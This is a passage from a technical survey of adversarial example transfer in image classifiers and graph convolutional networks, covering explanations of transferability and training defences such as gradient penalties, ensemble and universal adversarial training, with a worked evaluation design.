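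Crawford and colleagues found that SAM removes many artefacts but leaves the data features as fragile as before, since the smallest pixel change that altered them was the same with and without SAM. An attacker using a SAM surrogate may therefore use less of the budget on changes that matter only to that surrogate, which would help explain why attacks from these surrogates transfer so well. This can't be the whole explanation, because the gains from SAM appeared at a budget of 8, where few perturbations were pure artefacts.

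The features a network learns also depend on how it processes the data, not only on what the data contain. Ilyas and colleagues made a second training set meant to keep only the features that a robust network uses, and ordinary training on it gave a fairly robust model. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, the model's accuracy under attack was 42 per cent at a pixel change of 3 but only 2 per cent at 8, compared with 62 per cent for adversarial training. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) took a gap of this sort as a sign that robust features are not enough to make a model robust. Crawford and colleagues instead concluded that the model had still learned fragile features from images meant to lack them, because about 90 per cent of the successful perturbations at 8 also had a clear effect on the comparison networks.

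### Features that overlap inside a network

A newer line of work looks for the weakness in how networks store features. A layer with $d$ units has room for only $d$ directions at right angles, but a network may need to represent many more features than that. It can do so by letting their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. If feature $j$ has direction $v_j$ and strength $a_j$, reading it off the layer gives

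$$a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \, (v_j^\top v_i)$$

The sum is interference from the other features. It is usually small because few features are active at once in a normal input. But an attacker can activate many features together, choosing ones whose interference favours the target label.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues tested this in small artificial networks where they could calculate the best attack from the directions alone. The perturbations found by gradient search had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the calculated ones. When the layer was wide enough for every class to have its own direction, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

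They then varied which features tended to occur together in the training data, and measured transfer between networks with different starting weights. With independent features, each network arranged its directions differently and attacks transferred 5 per cent of the time. When features occurred in pairs, the rate was 33 per cent. When the data linked all the features in a ring, so that neighbours often appeared together, the networks arranged their directions in nearly the same way and the rate was 98 per cent. Transfer can therefore be rare even between networks trained on the same task and the same kind of data, unless the data lead them to similar arrangements.

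Image data seem to produce similar overlap between classes in separately trained models. In vision transformers trained from different starting weights, the pattern of overlap correlated at 0.80 to 0.99 between networks, on four datasets. Classes that look alike, such as cats and dogs, had directions close together. However, the transfer rates come from toy models, and Stevinson and colleagues argue only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports that in toy models, changing the amount of superposition changes robustness, and changing robustness changes the amount of superposition. In a ResNet-18, it tested only the effect of robustness on superposition, because there was no way to control superposition directly.

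### Predictions that would separate the accounts

Models that use the same features should have similar gradients, so shared features and aligned gradients are compatible explanations of transfer. But gradients could also align because two models have the same architecture or were trained on the same individual examples. Experiments can separate these causes.

If the features belong to the kind of data rather than to particular examples, a trigger should still transfer when surrogate and victim are trained on disjoint data. Single-image perturbations do transfer under these conditions. The 2017 segmentation study cites earlier work in which they transferred between networks trained on disjoint subsets, and Demontis and colleagues also trained surrogates and victims on separate digits. The black-box test of GB-FGSM changed the data split, but both models still used the same graph. A cleaner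 test would divide a large citation graph into two halves with no papers or links in common.

The reverse test keeps the architecture and changes the data. Suppose we train two identical GCNs on papers about the same subjects, but remove the most distinctive words from one model's training papers. If triggers transfer because the models learn the same features from their data, triggers made of those words should fail on that model. They should lose much less of their effect if the alignment between the models comes from the architecture.

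Results from the artificial networks suggest that alignment predicts transfer better than shared data does. The networks with independent features had the same kind of training data but different best attacks, and attacks barely transferred between them. Shared data seem to matter because they usually produce alignment, so a surrogate trained on the victim's data can still be a poor one.

The accounts also imply different effects of hardening. If a trigger works through features that help on clean inputs, a model that stops using those features should lose some accuracy. It should also resist triggers from surrogates not used in its training, since those triggers rely on the same features. If hardening removes only artefacts specific to that model, it should keep its accuracy and remain vulnerable to those triggers.

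## How training can penalise a model's response to triggers

Whether a hardened model gives up shared features or only learns to ignore a few patterns depends largely on what its training loss penalises. With a trigger-response penalty, training lowers the usual loss and the penalty together:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[J(\theta, x, y)\big] + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}\big[R(\theta, x, \delta)\big]$$

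$R$ is the response to trigger $\delta$ on input $x$, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much $R$ counts. Adding $\delta$ to an image means changing its pixels, while adding it to a paper in Cora means linking that paper to a fake one that contains the words in $\delta$. Methods define $R$ differently and get the trigger from different sources, and these choices determine which cause of transfer the penalty acts on.

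### Correct labels on triggered inputs

The most direct choice is adversarial training, which trains the model on triggered inputs with their true labels, so that $R = J(\theta, x + \delta, y)$. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, 2018) weights the triggered inputs by $\sigma$ and the clean ones by $1 - \sigma$, which is the same objective with $\lambda = \sigma/(1 - \sigma)$.

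A small trigger $\delta$ raises the loss by about $\delta^\top g$, where $g$ is the model's input gradient. Training can reduce this increase by making $g$ smaller or by turning it away from $\delta$. If the trigger never changes, turning $g$ is easier, because the model only has to change its response to the words in that trigger. The penalty then mainly reduces the alignment between $g$ and the surrogates' gradients, and only for surrogates that would produce a similar trigger.

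Results on images are consistent with this. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) reports only marginal gains from training on precomputed triggers, and Mummadi and colleagues suspect that the models overfit to the fixed set of triggers.

The effect changes if the defender computes a new FGSM perturbation for every input at every step. The perturbation then changes with $g$, so $\delta^\top g$ always equals $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the entries in $g$. Training can reduce this term only by making the gradient smaller. For this reason, *L 1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense* (2019) describes adversarial training as approximately a penalty on gradient size.

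Training on a separate perturbation for each input is stricter than a defence against triggers needs to be. An attacker who can choose a new perturbation for every input can always do at least as much damage as one who must use the same perturbation for all of them. Mummadi and colleagues use this to show that such training also limits the harm from triggers, though it considerably reduces accuracy on clean inputs.

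Building a new trigger for every batch of training images is too slow, because a good trigger needs many images. Mummadi and colleagues compromise by splitting each batch into small groups and computing one shared perturbation per group, so a batch of 64 images in groups of eight gives eight perturbations. This takes about as long as computing 64 separate ones, because the method needs the same gradients and only averages them within each group. Larger groups produce perturbations that are more like a real trigger.

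### Differences between clean and triggered outputs

A defender can also compare the model's output with and without the trigger, and penalise any difference:

$$R = D\big(p(x), \, p(x + \delta)\big)$$

$p(x)$ is the list of label probabilities for $x$, and $D$ measures how far apart two such lists are. TRADES, which *Defense That Attacks* lists as a variant of adversarial training, uses a penalty based on $D$ for single-image perturbations.

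The penalty doesn't need the true label. This helps on citation graphs, where most papers are unlabelled. Chen and colleagues trained on only 10 per cent of each graph, but the defender could also apply the penalty to many of the remaining papers, provided that some are held out for the final test.

In a GCN without its ReLU, the words in the fake paper shift a margin by $a_v \sum_i x_i r_i$, the fake paper's weight times the sum of its words' scores. Penalising the square of this shift lowers the scores of the trigger's words but doesn't directly affect the scores of other words. Like correct-label training on a fixed trigger, this mainly reduces the model's alignment with the surrogate that supplied the trigger.

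The GCN uses the same table of weights for real and fake papers, so without the ReLU it can't give "chromosome" less weight in a fake paper than in a real one. The ReLU gives it a little more flexibility, so it might learn, for example, to discount a neighbourhood with implausibly many words strongly associated with one subject.

Graphs add a complication, because even an empty fake paper takes weight from the real ones. A penalty on the whole difference would therefore count this unavoidable dilution against the model. The defender could avoid this by comparing the trigger with an empty fake paper in the same place.

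### The size of the input gradient

A third option uses no trigger. In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) penalise the squared length of the input gradient:

$$R = \|\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\|_2^2$$

Penalising a model's response to triggers directly reduces what Demontis and colleagues call the size of the victim's gradient, so it should weaken triggers optimised on any surrogate or on the victim itself. It does not directly reduce the alignment between the surrogate's gradient and the victim's. If all the victim's word scores fell by half, the angle between the two gradients would stay the same, but each trigger would shift the victim's margin only half as far.

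The penalty should measure the gradient's size in a way that matches the attacker's budget. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) penalises the gradient's squared length when the total length of the attacker's change is limited, and the squared sum of its absolute values when the change to each pixel is limited. For a fake paper with $q$ words, the matching measure is the sum of the $q$ largest word scores. In a GCN without its ReLU, penalising this sum is the same as penalising the response to an LGCB trigger that the defender rebuilds at every step.

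Computing the penalty takes extra work, because training has to differentiate a gradient. For a vision transformer, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, count five passes through the network per batch, compared with two for ordinary training and eight for adversarial training with a three-step attack. The 2019 paper avoids differentiating the gradient by taking a small step of length $h$ in the gradient's direction $d$ and measuring how much the loss changes:

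$$\|\nabla_x J\|_2^2 \approx \left(\frac{J(\theta, x + h d, y) - J(\theta, x, y)}{h}\right)^2$$

Both versions of the penalty measure the model's response only very close to each training input. *L 1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense* also raises this old objection. It is stronger for graphs, because adding a word to the fake paper changes that word's value from 0 straight to 1, and the ReLU can hide the word's effect while the paper is empty. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that the penalty failed on an image network with ReLUs but worked once they replaced these with smooth functions. This suggests the penalty may also work poorly on the GCN that Chen and colleagues attacked.

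### Rebuilding the trigger during training

A model that has learned to ignore one trigger may still respond to others. The defender can therefore search for a new trigger as the model changes, which turns training into a contest between the two:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{|\delta| \leq \epsilon} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} J(\theta, x_i + \delta, y_i)$$

The inner part is the search that Shafahi and colleagues used to build universal perturbations. Running this search in full after each change to the weights would take far too long, so they keep a single trigger throughout training and alternate two small updates. On each batch, they first adjust the weights to lower the loss on the triggered images. Then they take one FGSM step on the trigger to raise the loss, and clip the trigger to the budget.

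The extra update doubles the computation needed for training. Another version gets both gradients from the same backward pass, which adds almost no computation but gives weaker protection. Mummadi and colleagues question whether a trigger that changes so little at each step can keep up with the changing weights.

A model that trains only against the latest trigger may also become vulnerable again to an earlier one. To prevent this, Pérolat, Malinowski and colleagues (2018), in *Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, use fictitious play, a method from game theory in which each player responds to all of the opponent's past moves. They build a new trigger every 5,000 training steps, add it to a collection, and train on the clean images together with every trigger so far. The collection takes little storage because each trigger is one image.

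Because the trigger comes from the model under training, turning the gradient away from it brings no lasting benefit, as the next search will follow the gradient's new direction. If the search works well, the model can lower the penalty only by reducing the largest average response that any trigger within the budget can produce. Min–max training therefore acts on gradient size, as the gradient penalty does, but it measures the effect of a full-sized trigger, averaged over inputs.

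The third factor Demontis and colleagues identify is the variance of the surrogate's loss. None of these penalties protects the victim through this factor, because the attacker chooses the surrogate. The variance matters when an attacker uses the hardened model itself as a surrogate.

### A training loop for a GCN

Nobody seems to have published a test of a GCN trained against GB-FGSM. Chen and colleagues tested no defence and left the question for later work. The following loop is therefore an illustration of how a defender could combine their attack with the methods above:

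1. Train an ordinary GCN for a while, so that its gradients carry some information about the subjects.
2. For each target label, run GB-FGSM on the current model to build a fake paper with $q$ words, and add it to a collection.
3. Pick a target label and one of its fake papers from the collection. Link copies to a random group of training papers that don't belong to the target subject.
4. Compute the loss on the clean graph, add $\lambda$ times the correct-label loss on the triggered papers, and update the weights.
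5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for $K$ training steps, then return to step 2.
6. Stop when freshly built triggers no longer become less successful on validation papers.

Step 3 uses only some of the training papers because the GCN averages over neighbours twice. If two neighbouring papers each had a fake paper, both fakes would affect both papers, and the model would train against a stronger attack than intended.

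The defender first has to choose the target labels. For Cora, the defender needs only seven triggers if each has to work on papers from every other subject. But a trigger might work only from one subject to another, and there are 42 such combinations. *DECK* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier hardening method, MOTH, that builds triggers in both directions between two classes and picks the most promising pair in each round instead of working through them all. A GCN defender could similarly give more training steps to the labels whose triggers currently succeed most often. Leaving out a label would be risky, because training would not directly penalise its words.

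The choice of model for step 2 determines what the GCN learns to resist. Using triggers from the current GCN gives the min–max form. Using triggers from a fixed set of ordinary surrogates takes less compute, because the defender builds them only once, but it mostly trains the GCN to differ from those surrogates. A defender could also use a mix of both kinds of trigger.

Raising the weight $\lambda$ makes the model more resistant to triggers but less accurate on clean inputs. Ross and Doshi-Velez tried a range of weights for their gradient penalty and chose the one that gave the best accuracy against transferred FGSM perturbations while keeping at least 97 per cent of the model's normal accuracy. The same rule would work here. The triggers used to choose $\lambda$ should come from different surrogates than the triggers in the final test, or the choice will bias the result in the defence's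 favour.

Most of the cost comes from rebuilding the triggers. GB-FGSM computes one gradient per word, so with $L$ target labels the loop needs, on average,

$$2 + \frac{qL}{K}$$

gradient computations per training step, compared with one for ordinary training. For Cora with 100 words, seven labels and a rebuild every 20 steps, this comes to 37. By the running times that Chen and colleagues report, each rebuild would take about 3 seconds, so ten rebuilds over 200 training steps would add half a minute. Rebuilding at every step would add almost ten minutes. On BlogCatalog, with six labels and 400 keywords, ten rebuilds would take 12 minutes and 200 would take about four hours.

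LGCB would require negligible compute. But because it leaves out the ReLU, training a GCN against it could lower the penalty by shifting the GCN's response to parts of the network that LGCB doesn't cover, making the GCN appear safer than it is. A sensible compromise would be to use LGCB for most rebuilds and GB-FGSM for occasional rebuilds and for testing.

### What a penalty does to the six-word example

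The earlier six-word example shows how a penalty can defeat a trigger without removing the underlying weakness. Surrogate A's trigger, words 1 and 2, shifted victim B's margin by 0.84, enough to overcome a gap of 0.6. Suppose the defender trains B against this trigger, which lowers B's scores for the two words to 0.2 and 0.1 and leaves its other scores unchanged. Suppose also that an attacker trains A with the same penalty, which lowers A's scores for both words to 0.

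| Word | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate A, ordinary | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −1.0 | 0.1 |
| Surrogate A, hardened | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −1.0 | 0.1 |
| Victim B, ordinary | 2.4 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −1.2 | 2.4 |
| Victim B, hardened | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −1.2 | 2.4 |

With a weight of 0.2 for the fake paper, the old trigger now shifts B's margin by only

$$0.2 \times (0.2 + 0.1) = 0.06$$

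and fails. But an attacker who can read B's weights now picks words 3 and 6:

$$0.2 \times (0.9 + 2.4) = 0.66$$

This still flips the label. The white-box shift fell by less than a third, from 0.96 to 0.66, while the shift from the old trigger fell by 93 per cent.

The attacker can find the new pair without B's weights. Words 3 and 6 also score highest in the hardened version of A, so a trigger optimised on that model shifts B's margin by the same 0.66. The trigger shifts hardened A's margin by only 0.10, so a defender who tested A alone would think it safe at this budget.

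Hardening B reduces its cosine with ordinary A from 0.81 to 0.23, but the cosine between the two hardened models is 0.57. Much of B's apparent resistance came from no longer resembling ordinary models, and using a surrogate with the same training restores part of that resemblance.

This result depends on the numbers chosen. If A's scores for words 1 and 2 had fallen to 0.2 and 0.1, as B's did, optimising against A would select words 3 and 1, which would shift B by only 0.22. Defenders therefore have to test against attacks that use a hardened surrogate, though such attacks may not succeed.

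A second round of training could penalise words 3 and 6 as well. If it used only the new trigger, the clean loss might push the scores for words 1 and 2 back up, since they presumably help the model label real papers. Keeping the old trigger in the collection would prevent this. With all four words penalised, B would have little evidence left for the target label, and its clean accuracy would probably fall.

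### Four tests for a hardened model

If the defender had tested B only with the trigger used in training, B would have looked almost immune. A convincing evaluation needs at least four sources of triggers. The table shows each of them used against hardened B, with the same budget of two words and gap of 0.6. The fresh ordinary surrogate is a model whose scores match B's before hardening.

| Source of the trigger | Words | Shift in B's margin | Does the label flip? |
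|---|---|---|---|
| Training trigger, from ordinary A | 1, 2 | 0.06 | No |
| Fresh ordinary surrogate | 1, 6 | 0.52 | No |
| Hardened A | 3, 6 | 0.66 | Yes |
| B itself (white-box) | 3, 6 | 0.66 | Yes |

If the triggers used in training still work, the training has failed, perhaps because $\lambda$ was too small. If they no longer work, the model has learned to resist the patterns it saw, but we know little about any others. Tao and colleagues report that retraining removed the natural backdoors they had studied, but we can't tell from that result alone whether a new search would find more.

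Fresh triggers from ordinary surrogates represent an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. If they succeed where the training triggers fail, the model has memorised particular patterns. If they also fail, the model resists the black-box attacks that work on ordinary models, though possibly only because its gradient now points in a different direction.

This test needs more than one surrogate. In the example, ordinary A would have produced the training trigger again, with a shift of 0.06, while the other surrogate came within 0.08 of flipping the label. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) found that attacks built on one model still worked on another trained from a different random seed, and that attacks built on several models were almost as effective as direct attacks on the target. The surrogates should therefore vary in starting weights, training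 papers and layers, and some triggers should target several of them together.

An attacker who knows how the defender trained the victim can harden a surrogate the same way on similar data, then optimise new triggers against it. If these triggers succeed against the victim while those from ordinary surrogates fail, as in the example, hardening has moved the shared weakness to other words. The defence then works only as long as attackers don't copy it. If triggers from both kinds of surrogate fail, hardening has reduced transfer more generally.

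An attacker builds a white-box trigger from scratch by searching the hardened model directly. Pérolat and colleagues did something similar during training, scoring each version of their model on a new trigger built after that version had finished learning from the earlier triggers. If white-box triggers succeed but transferred ones fail, the model still has a weakness, but other models don't share it. That would be a success for a defender whose weights stay secret. If white-box triggers also fail, the model has probably become less sensitive to triggers in general.

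White-box triggers should do at least as well as transferred ones, since the attacker knows more about the model. If they do worse, the search has probably failed, for instance because hardening has made the gradients uninformative (gradient masking). The evaluator then needs a better search before drawing any conclusion about the model.

All four tests should use the same papers and the same budget, and include an ordinary victim for comparison. A small budget can hide a weakness. With a budget of four words, ordinary A would choose words 1, 2, 3 and 6, and its trigger would shift hardened B by 0.72 and flip the label. The evaluator should also report clean accuracy and the success rate of random fake papers, since a model that ignores most words would pass every test but be of little use.

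The share carried over can mislead when models are hardened, because hardening changes the white-box rate in its denominator. In the example, the transferred trigger achieved 88 per cent of the white-box shift before hardening. When both the surrogate and the victim are hardened, it achieves 100 per cent, although the shift has fallen from 0.84 to 0.66. A defence can thus weaken each trigger while making transfer look more complete, so the evaluator should also report the raw success rates.

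### Resisting triggers and passing them on

All four tests treat the hardened model as the victim, so if triggers built on ordinary surrogates fail on it, its users are safer. An experimenter could also measure transfer with the hardened model as the surrogate, by building triggers on it and trying them on other models. If those triggers fail, the users of the other models are safer, but the hardened model may be as vulnerable as before.

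In the example, the trigger from hardened B fails on ordinary A, where words 3 and 6 shift the margin by only 0.10. This failure does not show that hardening stops transfer, because the same trigger shifts the margin of hardened B by 0.66 and would do the same to any model with the scores that B had before hardening.

A gradient penalty smooths a model's loss, which can protect the model from transferred attacks but also make it a better surrogate for attacking other models. Ross and Doshi-Velez found that models trained with the penalty resisted perturbations built on other models, while perturbations built on the penalised models fooled all the others. *Defense That Attacks* therefore recommends measuring both how well a defended model resists transferred attacks and how well attacks built on it transfer.

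To separate the effects, an experimenter can train several ordinary and several hardened models and test every combination of surrogate and victim. Comparing ordinary and hardened victims, with the surrogates held fixed, shows how much hardening protects a model. The experimenter can then hold the victims fixed and compare surrogates to see whether triggers optimised on a hardened model work better against other models.

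## What the image experiments show

Experiments on image classifiers come closest to testing whether adversarial training reduces transfer. Some measured transfer to adversarially trained models, but used perturbations made for single images rather than fixed triggers. Others trained models against fixed triggers, but most of these then built new triggers on the trained model itself, which is a white-box test and doesn't measure transfer.

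### Single-step training and gradient masking

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) found that transferred attacks could still fool an Inception v3 network trained on single-step perturbations of ImageNet images. This training takes little compute, because each perturbation needs only one gradient, and it had made the network resistant to single-step attacks. The network's developers had expected it to resist transferred attacks too, since the stronger iterative attacks rarely transferred.

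The perturbations came from a variant of FGSM that pushes each picture towards the label the model finds least likely, changing each pixel by at most 16 on the 0-to-255 scale. An attacker without the hardened network's weights did better than one who had them. The hardened network mislabelled 36.3 per cent of pictures when the perturbations came from an ordinary Inception v4, but only 26.6 per cent when they came from its own gradients. An ordinary Inception v3 mislabelled 43.8 per cent with perturbations from Inception v4 and 69.6 per cent with perturbations from its own gradients.

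Hardening still helped against transfer. Both versions of Inception v3 mislabelled 22.0 per cent of clean pictures. Transferred perturbations raised that error rate by 21.8 percentage points without hardening and 14.3 with it, a reduction of about a third. But the white-box test alone would have suggested a reduction of 90 per cent.

The cause lies in what this kind of training minimises:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[J(\theta, \, x + \eta(\theta, x), \, y)\big]$$

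Here $\eta(\theta, x)$ is the single-step perturbation computed from the model being trained. The loss depends on the weights $\theta$ both directly and through $\eta$, so training can lower it in two ways. The model can become robust to perturbations, or its gradient can become so unreliable that $\eta$ does little harm. In the second case, called gradient masking, the model is still vulnerable, but the loss bends so sharply close to each picture that the slope there is a poor guide to where the loss rises further out.

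Tramèr and colleagues found signs of masking. A single step reached 19 per cent of the loss from an iterative attack on an ordinary Inception v3, compared with 7 per cent on the hardened one. The cosine between the single-step and iterative perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02. Yet the average length of the gradient grew from 0.10 to 0.17. This contradicts the argument that training on fresh FGSM perturbations can succeed only by shrinking the gradient. The argument depends on the loss staying linear over the whole step, which was not the case here.

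Tramèr and colleagues exposed the weakness with a small change to the attack. They used half the perturbation budget on a random step, to get away from the sharp bends in the loss surface near each image, and the other half on a gradient step. This raised the hardened network's error rate from 26.6 to 64.8 per cent. Two gradient steps raised it only to 58.3 per cent, which means that near the images, a random direction was more useful to the attack than the network's gradient.

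*Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling* (2020) attributes masking to overfitting on single-step perturbations, and reports that its own single-step method produces models that resist both single-step and iterative attacks. Tramèr and colleagues think simple overfitting doesn't fully explain masking, because ordinary networks also found it easy to classify images perturbed using the hardened network. The hardened network had made the attack weaker as well as learning to withstand it.

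### Training on other models' perturbations

If the perturbations come from a fixed outside model, the network being trained can no longer weaken them. Tramèr and colleagues used such perturbations in a method they called ensemble adversarial training. For each batch, they picked one network at random, either the one being trained or one of two or three ordinary networks trained earlier, and used it to perturb half the pictures.

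They then attacked the result with perturbations from three ordinary networks not used in training. They applied five attack methods to each network separately and to all three together, for a total of 20 attacks. The table shows error rates, and the last column gives the rate under the most damaging attack.

| Network and training | Clean pictures | Single step on its own gradients | Worst transferred attack |
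|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, own perturbations only | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, own and two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, own and three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, own perturbations only | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
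| Inception ResNet v2, own and two fixed networks | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

For Inception ResNet v2, the worst transferred attack raised the error rate 24.8 percentage points above the clean rate before hardening and 6.8 points above it afterwards. Adding a third fixed network made little difference to Inception v3, so most of the benefit came from using perturbations from other networks at all, rather than from their variety.

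Tramèr and colleagues also tested the defence against an attacker who copies it. Perturbations built on one ensemble-trained Inception v3 did not fool the other. White-box attacks that used a random first step or several gradient steps succeeded about as often as they did on the network trained only on its own perturbations. The defence therefore seemed to reduce transfer without making the model less vulnerable to these white-box attacks.

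The protection held only until attacks improved. Tramèr and colleagues had derived a guarantee against future transferred attacks, but it applied only if those attacks were, on average, not much stronger than the ones used in training. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) broke that condition. Its attack averaged the surrogate's gradient over slightly shifted copies of the picture, which amounts to blurring the gradient. The perturbation then depends less on exactly which parts of the picture the surrogate uses.

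The table gives the share of 1,000 pictures that the three ensemble-trained networks mislabelled. All the perturbations came from the same four ordinary networks, with a budget of 16.

| Attack | Inception v3, two fixed networks | Inception v3, three fixed networks | Inception ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 27.5% | 23.7% | 13.4% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 50.5% | 48.3% | 32.8% |
| Random resizing and padding | 66.0% | 63.3% | 45.9% |
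| Random resizing and padding, blurred gradient | 84.8% | 82.7% | 78.0% |

Neither damage to the pictures nor unfamiliar surrogates can explain these results. A budget of 16 can damage a picture enough to cause errors on any model, but FGSM had the same budget and caused far fewer errors. The surrogates included an Inception v3 and an Inception ResNet v2, the designs that had supplied perturbations for training. The hardened networks had learned to resist weak perturbations from such networks, but stronger ones still transferred. By contrast, the choice of search method barely affected transfer for the GCN triggers described earlier.

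### Training against universal perturbations

Those experiments all used a new perturbation for each picture. Shafahi and colleagues instead trained networks to resist a single trigger for all pictures, which they kept updating during training. They then froze each network, optimised a new trigger against it, and measured accuracy on test pictures with that trigger added. The trigger could change each pixel value by at most 8 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet.

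| Network and training | Accuracy on clean pictures | Accuracy with a new trigger |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% |
| CIFAR-10, single-step perturbation for each picture | 91.4% | 51.0% |
| CIFAR-10, seven-step perturbation for each picture | 87.3% | 86.1% |
| CIFAR-10, universal adversarial training | 93.5% | 91.8% |
| CIFAR-10, low-cost version | 93.5% | 86.1% |
| ImageNet (AlexNet), ordinary | 56.4% | 3.9% |
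| ImageNet (AlexNet), universal adversarial training | 49.5% | 42.0% |
| ImageNet (AlexNet), low-cost version | 48.4% | 28.3% |

On CIFAR-10, the trigger lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 86 points, but lowered the accuracy of the network trained against universal triggers by less than 2. That training also reduced accuracy on clean images by less than 2 points. For AlexNet, an older and smaller network tested on the much harder ImageNet task, it reduced clean accuracy by about 7 points.

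These white-box results also bear on transfer. If the best possible trigger lowers a network's accuracy by 2 points, no trigger from a surrogate can lower it by more. This reasoning fails if the white-box search missed the best trigger, which gradient masking would cause.

Masking seems unlikely here. When Shafahi and colleagues attacked the hardened CIFAR-10 network with a separate 20-step perturbation for each picture, its accuracy fell to 17.2 per cent, so its gradients still led to damaging changes. The protection was also narrow, since the network had lost nearly all its response to fixed patterns of this size but remained very sensitive to patterns fitted to one picture. Testing it with triggers from several surrogates would show whether the white-box search missed anything.

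Mummadi and colleagues searched for the smallest pixel change at which one pattern makes a model mislabel 75 per cent of pictures. On CIFAR-10, this threshold was 14.9 for an ordinary ResNet with 93.3 per cent clean accuracy. They then tested shared adversarial training, which applies one perturbation to a group of pictures in each batch. Training with groups of 64 raised the threshold to 22.7 without any loss of accuracy, and to 44.1 for a model with 90 per cent accuracy. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, shared training raised the threshold from 8.4 to 25.6, while accuracy fell from 77.6 to 72.7 per cent.

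Training with a separate perturbation for each picture did nearly as well on CIFAR-10, with a threshold only about 5 lower at the same clean accuracy. Two older defences that relied on stored triggers did worse than either, and one of them, fictitious play, took about 20 times as long per pass through the data. The ranking was broadly the same when Mummadi and colleagues built the triggers with the 2016 method instead of their own search, so the protection wasn't specific to one way of finding triggers. They tested only white-box attacks.

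The street-scene experiment gives a reason why robustness to triggers and robustness to single-image perturbations can differ. The attacker wanted a segmentation network, which labels every pixel, to output a particular scene. The table shows the largest pixel change for which the search found no successful attack on the networks.

| Training | Fixed trigger | Perturbation for each picture |
|---|---|---|
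| Separate perturbation for each picture | 62.5 | 11 |
| Shared perturbations | 111.7 | 5.9 |

A trigger needed a change of only 19.9 to fool the ordinary network. A perturbation made for one picture can both add structure from the target scene and erase structure already there, such as the edge of a windowsill. A fixed trigger can only add structure, because the attacker doesn't know which picture it will cover. Shared training mostly teaches the network to resist added structure, which is what triggers rely on.

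### Hardening against natural backdoors

Tao and colleagues found natural backdoors in all 56 clean models they examined. They also hardened a CIFAR-10 network against two families of trigger other than universal perturbations. They retrained one copy on optimised patches and another on optimised changes of colour and style, building new triggers as training went on. They then searched each copy again for several types of trigger. The table shows the success rates of the triggers they found.

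| Type of trigger | Before hardening | After training on patches | After training on colour and style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch in a fixed place | 95% | 27% | 82% |
| Patch that changes with the picture | 75% | 11% | 53% |
| Colour filter | 48% | 36% | 0% |
| Change of style, such as sunrise light | 90% | 73% | 36% |
| Half of another picture | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clean accuracy | 93% | 91% | 92% |

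Hardening against fixed patches also helped against moving ones, so the network had done more than memorise particular patterns. But hardening carried over poorly between patches and changes of style. The type that uses half of a real picture hardly counts as a failure, since that half is genuine evidence for the picture's class. Tao and colleagues attribute the gains to the network losing low-level features it had overfitted to. They did not test the hardened copies against triggers from other models.

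An earlier method from the same group, *DECK*, targets changes that spread over the whole picture. Tao and colleagues use a separate network to measure how far the features of pictures in one class must move before most of those pictures receive the label of another class. Hardening ordinary networks with DECK increased this distance by 61 per cent on average and reduced their accuracy by 0.65 per cent. None of the five older methods they compared, including universal adversarial training, increased it by more than about 4 per cent.

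In one ImageNet example, a picture of a fish had to change by 20.0 before an ordinary network classified it as a bird, and by 22.9 after universal adversarial training. A defence that works against patterns within a pixel budget can therefore do little against a change of colour tone, which falls outside that budget.

### Trigger activation

Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025) made the most direct recent attempt to block transfer. In *Towards Model Resistant to Transferable Adversarial Examples via Trigger Activation*, they train a network to give the right label when a fixed pattern $\tau$ is present and to give all labels equal probability when it is absent. In use, the system adds $\tau$ to each picture before classifying it. An attacker's surrogate has no such pattern, so its gradients should not line up with the victim's.

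They support this with a first-order argument. In the simplest version, each entry of $\tau$ is $+\epsilon_t$ or $-\epsilon_t$ at random. With $C$ classes, the average loss is $\ln C$ on a plain picture, where the network is guessing, and close to 0 once $\tau$ is added. If the loss is linear between these two points and $G$ is its average gradient, then

$$\ln C + G^\top \tau \approx 0$$

Suppose also that every entry of $G$ has the opposite sign to the matching entry of $\tau$. The absolute values of $G$'s entries then add up to $\ln C / \epsilon_t$. An attacker who may change each pixel by $\epsilon$ can raise the average loss by at most $\epsilon$ times that sum:

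$$\Delta J \leq \frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon_t} \ln C$$

With ten classes, an attack budget of 8 and a pattern of size 64, the limit is 0.29, compared with a loss of 2.30 for guessing.

The bound depends on strong assumptions. Training fixes only the total $G^\top \tau$, not the sign of each entry, so the gradient can be larger than the bound implies. The loss is also unlikely to stay linear over a change of 64. In the experiments, accuracy under a standard transferred attack rose from 15 per cent with a pattern of size 1 to 70 per cent with size 8. With size 64 it rose only to 75 per cent, although the bound had shrunk by another factor of eight.

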